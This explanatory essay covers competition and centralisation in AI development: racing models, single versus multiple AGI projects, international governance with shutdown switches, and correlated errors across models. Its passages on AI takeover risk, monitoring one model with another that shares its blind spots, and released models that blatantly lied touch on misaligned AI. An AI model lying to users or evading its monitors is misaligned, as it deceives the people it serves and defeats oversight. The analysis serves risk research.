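Rival developers can limit each other's political power, but they may also rush each other. A developer that spends three months testing a new model may see a competitor release one first, and if being first matters enough, it has a reason to test less. A single developer would not face that pressure, but there might be nobody outside it with the knowledge and computing power to catch its mistakes. Researchers disagree about which arrangement is safer, largely because they disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

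### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the problem, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.

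The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team values a rival's success as much as its own if e is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much taking risks helps a team. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which is a small advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but a decisive one if they range from 0 to 0.1.

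Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, they all choose the same safety level:

s = μ / (en), or complete safety if μ is at least en

With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Suppose one team considers cutting its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning would rise by 0.01/μ, or half a percentage point. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e = 0.4, so the team would gain 0.002. But it already wins one race in five, and in those races the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, which lowers its average payoff by 0.002. The two effects cancel out, so the team has no reason to change its safety level.

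With two teams, the same cut in precautions would still add half a percentage point to a team's chance of winning. But each team wins half the races, so it suffers from its own carelessness much more often, and both choose complete safety. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team's precautions are less likely to matter, while the advantage of cutting them stays the same.

The formulas for the other cases show that information can add to the danger. These are the chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

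| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it must take enough risk itself that the runner-up cannot overtake it by being more reckless. This limits its safety level to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability and e is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. In the two-team race, the same leader would have chosen complete safety if it had known neither team's capability.

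Adding teams can occasionally make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, μ is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk is 3.0 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. When no team knows any team's capability, halving enmity cuts the risk with five teams from 60 to 20 per cent.

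The model is too simple for these percentages to be forecasts. Its teams choose their precautions once and compete for a single prize, and every precaution slows them down. Real developers release one model after another and can learn from small accidents. Some precautions also improve the product, such as preventing an agent from deleting a customer's files. These differences probably make real competition safer than the model implies. On the other hand, the losing teams in the model stop, whereas a real developer that came second could still cause a disaster later.

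Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring lines of research in which neglecting safety gives a team little advantage. The last two measures could make a race safer without reducing the number of developers.

### Four projects, four chances of disaster

Having more developers can increase the danger even if none of them rushes. A reader made this argument in an online discussion, *Should there be just one western AGI project*, by comparing each attempt to build AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls stand for safe AIs and others for misaligned ones, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Drawing one misaligned ball could be enough for a catastrophe, so the risk grows with the number of attempts.

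If each project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, it has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding one. The chance that at least one of four independent projects causes a disaster is therefore:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5 per cent

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| One project with a 5% risk | 5% |
| Four projects with independent risks of 5% | 18.5% |
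| Four projects that all fail together or not at all | 5% |
| Four projects with partly shared risks | 10.8% |
| Four independent projects, with 60% of failures contained | 7.8% |
| Four independent projects, with racing raising each risk to 8% | 28.4% |

If all four developers use the same training method and the only danger is a hidden flaw in it, the total risk is no higher than for one developer. Real projects would share some risks but not others. The fourth row is based on an assumed 3 per cent chance of a flaw that affects every project, plus enough separate risk to bring each project's total risk to 5 per cent.

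Other developers might also contain a failure, for example by using their own AI to find a rogue system and shut it down. If nobody could help a lone project contain its failure, four projects would be as safe as one only if the other three could contain about three quarters of failures. The reader doubted that defence would work so well, because destroying things is easier than protecting them and people are easy to kill or threaten. If so, building a safe AI three months before someone else builds a dangerous one would not help much.

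The same arithmetic can also favour several projects. If each of five independent projects had a 40 per cent chance of finding a reliable way to control AI, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. A defender of multiple projects in the discussion argued that a developer that succeeded could show regulators and customers that safe AI was possible, leaving the others without an excuse. But the others would benefit only if the developer shared its method, a valuable secret, or a government made them adopt it. The defender also accepted that one bad project might matter more than one good one once AI could design weapons capable of destroying the world.

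The total risk depends on how many dangerous models people train, as well as on how many organisations train them. A single project that trained four models in succession, each with an independent 5 per cent risk, would have a total risk of 18.5 per cent, the same as four projects that trained one each. But the single project could study each model before starting the next without a competitor going ahead.

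### The case against a single Western project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, weighed these questions in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025). They call development centralised if only one project does pre-training, the long first stage that produces a general model. The US government could do this by merging the developers or closing all but the leader. Strict rules for several developers would not count.

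A merger would largely end racing between Western developers, though teams inside the project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could have much of the same effect, for instance by requiring a central body to approve the training of any much more capable model. They also see some benefits in competition, which gives developers a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

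Customers may not reward safety very reliably. Later in the discussion, one participant noted that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including the participant, used them anyway because they were more capable.

A single project would also concentrate power, because it would have no Western rival to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would probably be closer to the government too, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The government could limit these dangers by making the project sell access or by restricting its lobbying. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government can reverse such policies, whereas a company with competitors must keep selling good products to survive.

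Information security is harder to judge. A thief who wants a model's weights has to break into only one of several developers, so the one with the weakest security matters most. One reader imagined an attacker with a 50 per cent chance of robbing a single project. If the attacker split their effort among three projects, and the chance fell to 33 per cent for each, the chance of at least one success would rise to about 70 per cent (1 − 0.67³).

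However, a national project would be a more tempting target and might employ more people who could leak its secrets. Hadshar and Davidson compare three laboratories of 100 people each with a government project that has grown to 1,000. They expect the US government could adequately protect two to five projects if it chose to. Companies' security needed much improvement when Hadshar and Davidson wrote. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.

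Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They stress that they are very uncertain, and that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

### The race with China

Merging American developers would still leave at least one important rival, China. Pooling their computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal American models. A larger project might also be slow and bureaucratic. Hadshar and Davidson count this as a disadvantage because it could shrink the lead, while one of their readers saw slower progress as a major advantage of centralising. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China,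 they would find it harder to pause even with a comfortable lead.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, defeats its own purpose. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Even if the project survived, its developers might lose control of something powerful enough to defeat an army. If they kept control, they would have enough power at home to end the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

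Katzke and Futerman therefore think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. These invented payoffs show how such a choice works:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to it and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better if p is more than one half, so inspections that build trust could stop the race. If racing while the other held back were worth 4 instead of 2, the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone would not stop the race then, because racing would be the better choice whatever the other state did.

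Katzke and Futerman believe inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would be distinct from civilian AI. This looks optimistic because companies train their most capable models partly to sell them. A data centre that trains a better coding assistant may look much like one that trains a superintelligence.

### If the main danger is the AI itself

Several readers thought that Hadshar and Davidson had underrated the danger of losing control of AI. One argued that their whole case depends on the assumption that an AI takeover is unlikely, because which people hold power matters only if people still hold it. Hadshar and Davidson say they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many researchers do.

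Whether centralising AI development is safer depends heavily on the risk of losing control of AI. As a rough calculation, suppose centralising would cut that risk by a fifth but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship by 4 percentage points, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control is 10 per cent, centralising removes only 2 points of it, which is less than the risk it adds. If the risk is 50 per cent, centralising removes 10 points and is clearly worth it.

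They replied in the discussion that even someone who thinks a takeover is likely should not assume that centralising would prevent one. Centralising might intensify the race with China, and regulation might make racing at home fairly harmless. The calculated fall of one fifth would then disappear or become an increase.

The positions later moved somewhat closer. One defender of multiple projects wrote that they had become more worried about racing and now thought two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six. This fits the models fairly well, because a second project adds a rival that can expose misconduct, while each further project brings less additional oversight and another source of risk.

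### Projects shared between companies or governments

Some proposals try to get the benefits of a single project without giving it so much power. Under one of them, the project would only pre-train models and test their safety, and at least six private companies would adapt those models and compete to sell them. No Western developer could race ahead by training a larger model, and the project could not sell services or lobby politicians. But it would still hold the most capable models, so much would depend on whether anyone could enforce the limits on how it used them.

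Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a network of independent, mostly government-funded non-profit laboratories in allied countries. The laboratories would share classified research only with each other. Several teams of experts could then check each other's work, and they would have no commercial reason to be first.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which would train frontier models together in very secure data centres. Belfield ranks it against a private project and a purely national one, with 1 as the best score:

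| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and the last row could outweigh all the others. Belfield expected cost to push governments and companies to work together, because a leading data centre might soon need hundreds of billions of dollars. But the largest technology companies combined were already spending on that scale in 2026, so they need partners less than Belfield expected. Allies have more bargaining power over chips, because the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make them. Belfield still expects that the US government would make the final decisions, and that allies would restrain it mainly by threatening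 to leave.

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, gave allies more formal power. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed a further 12.5 percentage points from other members. For certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members could not agree within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held that share, so the Europeans could delay a launch but could not block it if those three sided with the United States.

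Intelsat reached every inhabited continent by 1969 and held a near-monopoly for over a decade. Its success shows that allies can share an important commercial technology, but AGI would be harder to share. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, but they would want to use AGI itself. The United States also agreed to renegotiate Intelsat's rules, which capped its vote at 40 per cent from 1973, but a government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power might refuse such terms.

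Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the design. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could win most decisions alone. Releasing a model's weights or changing its basic goals would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founding countries.

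Voting rules would do little to constrain a member that could seize the AI, so the plan puts half of the data centres outside the United States, gives every founder's leaders a switch that can shut the data centres down, and divides the encrypted weights among the founders. These safeguards would have to work even if the American government tried to disable the switches on its own territory, and nobody has tested anything like them on this scale.

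Forethought's 2026 note tentatively argues for an international project over private development, while Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose a single Western project. These conclusions are compatible if several governments can restrain each other within one project. If the United States could ignore its partners, an international project would have most of the dangers of a national one.

### One ruler or no one in charge

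Some of the fear of a single project is that it could lead to a "singleton", which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI.

A singleton is an actor so powerful that nobody can challenge it. A single Western developer would not be one as long as courts, voters or other countries could stop it, and competition could still produce one if a competitor won completely. A singleton could end dangerous races because it would have no rivals, but nobody could correct it if it had bad goals. One defender of multiple projects was more worried about a misaligned singleton than about a misaligned AI in a world that also had powerful, well-behaved AIs.

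A world with many well-behaved AIs could still go wrong. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is to blame. In one, companies automate their management and come to trade mainly with each other. One runs mines, another builds factories and a third supplies electricity, and together they can eventually operate without people. Competition pushes each company to keep producing, because any that slows down to protect people loses business to the others.

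Critch calls this kind of process "robust" because it continues no matter who carries out each part. If one reckless chief executive or misaligned AI were removed, another would take its place. One objection is that an AI that truly served a company's shareholders would not use up the air and water they need to live. But shareholders who saw the danger could not remove it by restraining their own company, because the others would carry on. They would need a law or agreement that bound all the companies.

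Merging all AI developers into one would not by itself prevent this failure, because that developer could sell the same well-behaved model to 10,000 competing companies, and each could use it to replace its managers. The danger in Critch's stories depends on competition among organisations run by AI, whereas the race model concerns competition among AI developers.

### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over the next five years. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

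The experts rated the severity of each risk from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), first assuming no new safeguards. Competitive dynamics, a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, averaged 3.49, and the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophic harm. Only AI with dangerous capabilities had as high a severity score. Power centralisation was also among the five most severe risks.

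In the study by Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, the worldwide collapse of democracy or a financial loss of over $100 billion. American technology shares lost about ten times that much after DeepSeek released R1, so some experts may have had much milder events in mind than others. The researchers also caution that the percentages summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. The study did not ask whether one developer would be safer than several.

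The experts then assumed that governments and companies adopted practical safeguards. They still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, including power centralisation but not competitive dynamics. They apparently expected these safeguards to work better against competitive dynamics than against concentrated power. Hadshar and Davidson rely on a similar judgement when they prefer several regulated projects to one.

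## Whether many competitors produce different kinds of AI

Developers can catch or contain each other's failures only if their systems don't all fail in the same way. Competition does not guarantee this diversity, because developers can compete for the same customers with systems that are alike in design, in values and in the mistakes they make.

Suppose ten firms each sell a tenth of all medical chatbots and train them on nearly the same data with nearly the same methods. The HHI is only 1,000, and a hospital can bargain over price. But if one chatbot overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs, the other nine probably will too. This is a monoculture, in which many people rely on the same or similar systems that fail together. Now suppose a single firm sells every medical chatbot but offers ten models that work in different ways. The HHI is 10,000 and the firm can set prices without competition,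 but a hospital could use one model to check another and catch the mistake.

### Two employers and one algorithm

People who worry about monoculture often compare it to a field with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use an algorithm from an outside vendor. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both employers the same ranking.

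In an invented example, there are three candidates. Ana is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. Each employer's recruiters rank Ana first 60 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 80 per cent of the time. Any ranking that doesn't put her first puts her last. An employer's chance of hiring Ana is then:

| | The other employer uses its recruiters | The other employer uses the algorithm |
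|---|---|---|
| Uses its own recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| Uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40 per cent chance of hiring Ana, compared with 42 per cent if both had used their own recruiters. The chance is lower because both employers miss her whenever the shared algorithm does, while two separate teams would both miss her only 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

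The result depends on the kind of mistake. If a faulty ranking put Ana second instead of last, the second employer to choose from the shared ranking would always hire her. Kleinberg and Raghavan found some kinds of mistake for which sharing a ranking makes no difference, and some for which it helps. The loss may also be small. In one of their cases with three candidates, the people hired were worth about 4 per cent less in total. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market, concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare in that market.

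Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single algorithm can combine many independent judgements. They simulated employers choosing among 1,000 candidates. Employers that all used the average of their separate estimates hired the best people, followed closely by employers that each used their own estimate. Employers that shared one ordinary estimate did worst. The shared average resembles the single firm with ten different models, because the diversity is inside the shared product. But someone still has to pay for the separate estimates, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical.

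Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the objection that a monoculture may stop learning. If a good restaurant's first few customers happen to have a bad evening, a single recommendation service may stop suggesting it and never correct the mistake. Several services with separate records are less likely to all drop it. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, society identified the better of two options more often when more algorithms learned independently.

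### How often models make the same mistake

These theories matter for AI only if models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, of 349 models and 12,032 questions, they picked the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent at random.

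Models from the same company agreed more often in their mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Competition to build the most accurate model may therefore make the surviving models more alike.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-analysed the same data and adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Two models may both fail a question because it is hard, just as two students who have never met will both fail the hardest questions in an exam. After this adjustment, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it reversed.

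However, the method estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a flaw that every model shares looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated to each other, and their similarity appeared only after other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the full set of models was diverse or so uniform that the method missed it.

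For someone who uses one model to check another, the explanation matters less than the result. If both fail on the same questions, the check fails, whether the cause is a shared flaw or a hard question. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept a fraction p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability:

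p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), they both accept the same 4 per cent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, this share rises to 9.8 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2 per cent, but halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2 per cent.

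Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open-weight models from five families. They read each model's judgement from both its internal activity and its written answers. By one such measure, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. By another, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. A hospital choosing a second model to check its first should therefore give more weight to the second model's accuracy than to who made it.

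Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that n correlated judges are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put the average correlation between copies of the same model at 0.68, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.26, ten models would be worth three. Gorbett and colleagues cite research that found that a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes.

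Models from the biggest competitors can make very similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. The training data probably included some of the outcomes, which may have distorted these figures.

### Similar answers where no answer is right

Models also resemble each other on requests that have no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. It measured how similar the answers were with a program that turns a text's meaning into a list of numbers. On a scale where identical texts score 1, answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. For example,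 two models from different companies both began an advertisement for phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the similarity. Two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a subject and a style. A score of 0.8 is therefore less extreme than it looks next to the 0.1 or so for answers to unrelated requests. The effect was smaller when measured against answers to the same request, but it was still present. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

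Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a human habit. Neither study included a sample of human answers for comparison.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, made such a comparison for simpler requests. Parikh asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories and to pick any word, repeating each request eight times. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95 per cent of those for tools. When asked for any word, the models picked "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

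Rivalry between countries did not add much variety either. Parikh scored how unusual each model's answers were in bits, where one more bit means the answers are half as common among the other models. Leading American developers' models averaged 1.54 bits and Chinese developers' models 1.59. A buyer who switches from an American model to a Chinese one may get a different price and different political limits, but would probably still get the same kind of AI.

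### Why competitors' models are alike

Developers build their models in much the same way. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of AI and legal judgement, lists overlapping collections of web pages, similar designs, the same basic task of predicting the next piece of text, and similar methods of fine-tuning. Some developers also train on other models' outputs, which can pass on those models' mistakes. Jiang and colleagues suspect that such machine-written text contributes to the similarity between models, but they couldn't test this because developers keep their training data secret.

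Models with published intermediate versions give better evidence. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that models already tended to give similar answers after the first stage of training, on general text, and that later stages amplified this tendency. Parikh found that the largest single step towards the common answers came when developers trained a model on examples of good replies. Developers could therefore get more variety by changing the later stages, but some of the similarity would probably remain as long as they start with the same web pages.

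Shared benchmarks probably add to the pressure. To lead a ranking, a developer's model has to give the answers the test counts as correct. Most tests score each model alone, so they don't measure how an answer loses value when other models give it too. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, showed this effect with a word game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S. "Salmon" is an excellent answer for someone playing alone but a poor one if everybody else says it. A model that does worse on its own can therefore still win users by giving valid answers that its rivals don't.

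Raghavan proved that stronger competition leads to more varied answers in such a market, though still less varied than would be best for everyone. The theory fits advertising or fiction, where novelty sells. There is less reason to expect variety in tax advice or medical diagnosis, where customers want the correct answer and gain nothing from a provider that makes unusual mistakes.

Users can get some variety by changing their prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for an original metaphor, or telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, made answers more varied by their numerical measures. The most common idea became less dominant, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

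### One model for many values

If competition doesn't produce models with different values, perhaps one model could represent several sets of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways of doing this. Suppose someone asks whether an elderly father should move into a care home.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Main difficulty |
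|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all the reasonable answers | Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective the user chooses, such as a Catholic one | It may reduce a tradition to a stereotype |
| Distributional | Recommends the move 60 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of a population would | Someone has to choose the population, and common views can be harmful |

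The first kind is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. The third is useful for predicting survey results but poorly suited to advising a family. Sorensen and colleagues also reported early evidence that standard alignment training makes models worse at this third kind, because it optimizes for an average of people's preferences.

Later researchers have built versions of these ideas. One system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with smaller ones for particular communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes a single small model trained to give several perspectives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods for steerable pluralism that adapt a model to a person's or group's preferences from a few examples.

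It is harder to tell whether a model has adopted the values it was given. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on organisations' decisions and found that, in one field, models were about equally accurate even when they differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's reasoning. So a model could match a bank's past lending decisions while giving weight to factors the bank considers irrelevant, and the difference might show only when an unusual applicant applied.

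An adjustable model also needs limits. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a developer may want to rule out some perspectives, such as hateful ones, and that any such choice is partly arbitrary. If everyone used one model, its developer would make that choice for everyone unless the law decided it. A legislature could set the outer limits and leave the rest to users, but a government with that power might also forbid perspectives critical of itself. If several developers set different limits, someone who objects to one model's limits can use another. Users with enough skill can also change the limits of an open-weight model themselves.

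One adjustable model could therefore serve people with different values better than ten rigid models that all give the same advice. But it would do much less to diversify errors. The Catholic and secular versions would give different advice about the care home, but if the underlying model had the wrong dose for the father's heart medicine, both would probably repeat it.

### When a shared flaw appears

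Suppose ten hospitals each rely on a model with a 5 per cent chance of a dangerous hidden flaw. If they all use the same model, there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten fail. If they use ten models with independent flaws, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one fails (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but almost no chance that all do. The average number of failures is 0.5 in both cases, but patients can go to another hospital unless all ten fail.

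The same problem affects safety measures that use AI to monitor AI. Engineers often rely on defence in depth, adding several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that this works only if the safeguards fail under different conditions. A developer that uses a second model to look for dangerous behaviour in the first gains little if both have the same blind spot.

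A shared model that runs on the developer's servers does have an advantage, because once someone finds the flaw, one repair protects every hospital. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect when the outcome depends on one algorithm than on many interacting ones. Ten firms with near-identical models can have the disadvantages of both arrangements, because they share the flaw but each has to repair its own model, and the first to discover the flaw may not disclose it.

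Inspectors can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. Two models that accept both claims must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Inspectors need evidence from outside the models, such as a patient's blood test, to distinguish these errors from agreement on the truth.

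## The case for developing many kinds of technology instead of ever larger models

Competition among AI developers has so far produced many versions of much the same model. Some researchers think variety depends on what people build as well as on how many companies build it. They favour technological pluralism, which means investing in many technical approaches and purposes instead of one dominant line of development.

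### *How AI Fails Us*

Seven researchers from fields including economics, computer science and political theory made a prominent case for pluralism nearly a year before ChatGPT appeared. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, criticised what they called "actually existing AI". They meant the vision that OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory shared at the time, along with the money and research devoted to it. They saw three commitments in it:

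1. Competition with people: developers measure progress by whether a machine matches or beats human performance.
2. Autonomy: the machine should work without human input or oversight.
3. Centralisation: a small group of engineers directs the money and makes the decisions.

They objected to these aims but thought many of the techniques, such as neural networks, were useful. They praised one DeepMind project, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Computers were already better than people at this task, and the predictions help medical researchers do their own work.

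Their economic argument is that human performance is a poor target. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document. A machine that does the job equally well for $95 takes all the translator's work but saves the customer only $5. A much worse machine would take no work, and one that cost $1 to use would take all of it but save the customer $99. The harm is therefore greatest relative to the benefit when the machine is about as good and as expensive as the person. This may be temporary, though, because a developer whose machine reaches human level can keep improving it and cutting its cost.

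Siddarth and colleagues also argue that intelligence is social. People solve hard problems by talking to each other, dividing up the work and using what earlier generations learned. An autonomous system instead needs a measurable goal, and it may optimise the measure at the expense of what its designers wanted, a problem called Goodhart's law. A social network that maximises clicks, for example, may spread outrage. Siddarth and colleagues compare the engineers who set such goals to Soviet planners, who never knew enough about local conditions to run an economy from the centre.

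They recommend three other principles:

| Principle | What it would mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Complementarity | Design systems that support workers, and study afterwards how each technology affected jobs |
| Participation | Pay people for their data and labour, and give communities a say over models made from their data |
| Mutualism | Measure how a technology shifts wealth and power, and report this alongside a company's environmental and social record |

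The table gives a direction for policy but leaves out most details, such as who would pay and how to measure a shift in power. Siddarth and colleagues also accept that nobody has measured the combined value of the pluralist projects they admire.

### Whether autonomy requires few decision-makers

*How AI Fails Us* describes the link between autonomy and centralisation in two ways. The introduction says that pursuing autonomous AI that outperforms humans "necessarily implies" centralised decisions. A later passage calls centralisation "a practical consequence" of the other two commitments. The reasoning is that if people judge a machine by how much it does alone, its developers will put more resources into the machine and involve fewer people.

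The main evidence is OpenAI's GPT-3, an early language model. OpenAI had about 150 employees, and Microsoft invested $1 billion through it, or nearly $7 million per employee. Siddarth and colleagues estimate that Soviet investment per employee of the state planning agency was about the same in 1975.

In Winner's terms, autonomy is compatible with central control but does not require it, so the stronger claim is wrong. A hospital can run an open-weight agent that works alone for hours and still decide what the agent is for. Central control can also exist without autonomy. On a social network, people write every post themselves, but one company sets the rules for all of them. Technology that complements people does not guarantee dispersed control either. AlphaFold, for example, came from one of the three laboratories that Siddarth and colleagues criticised.

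The weaker claim is more plausible, but cost explains the link better than autonomy does. Developers found that larger models trained on more data became better at many tasks at once. These models now cost billions of dollars, so few organisations can build them. If hundreds of small programs had worked better, hundreds of companies might have built equally autonomous AI. The GPT-3 ratio also fits this explanation, since any project with expensive computers and few staff would have a similar ratio.

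The spread of older capabilities also suggests that high costs concentrate control of AI. Once a given level of ability becomes cheap enough to reproduce, open-weight developers match it within months, and thousands of organisations can then run it. Control spreads even though the models are no less autonomous than before.

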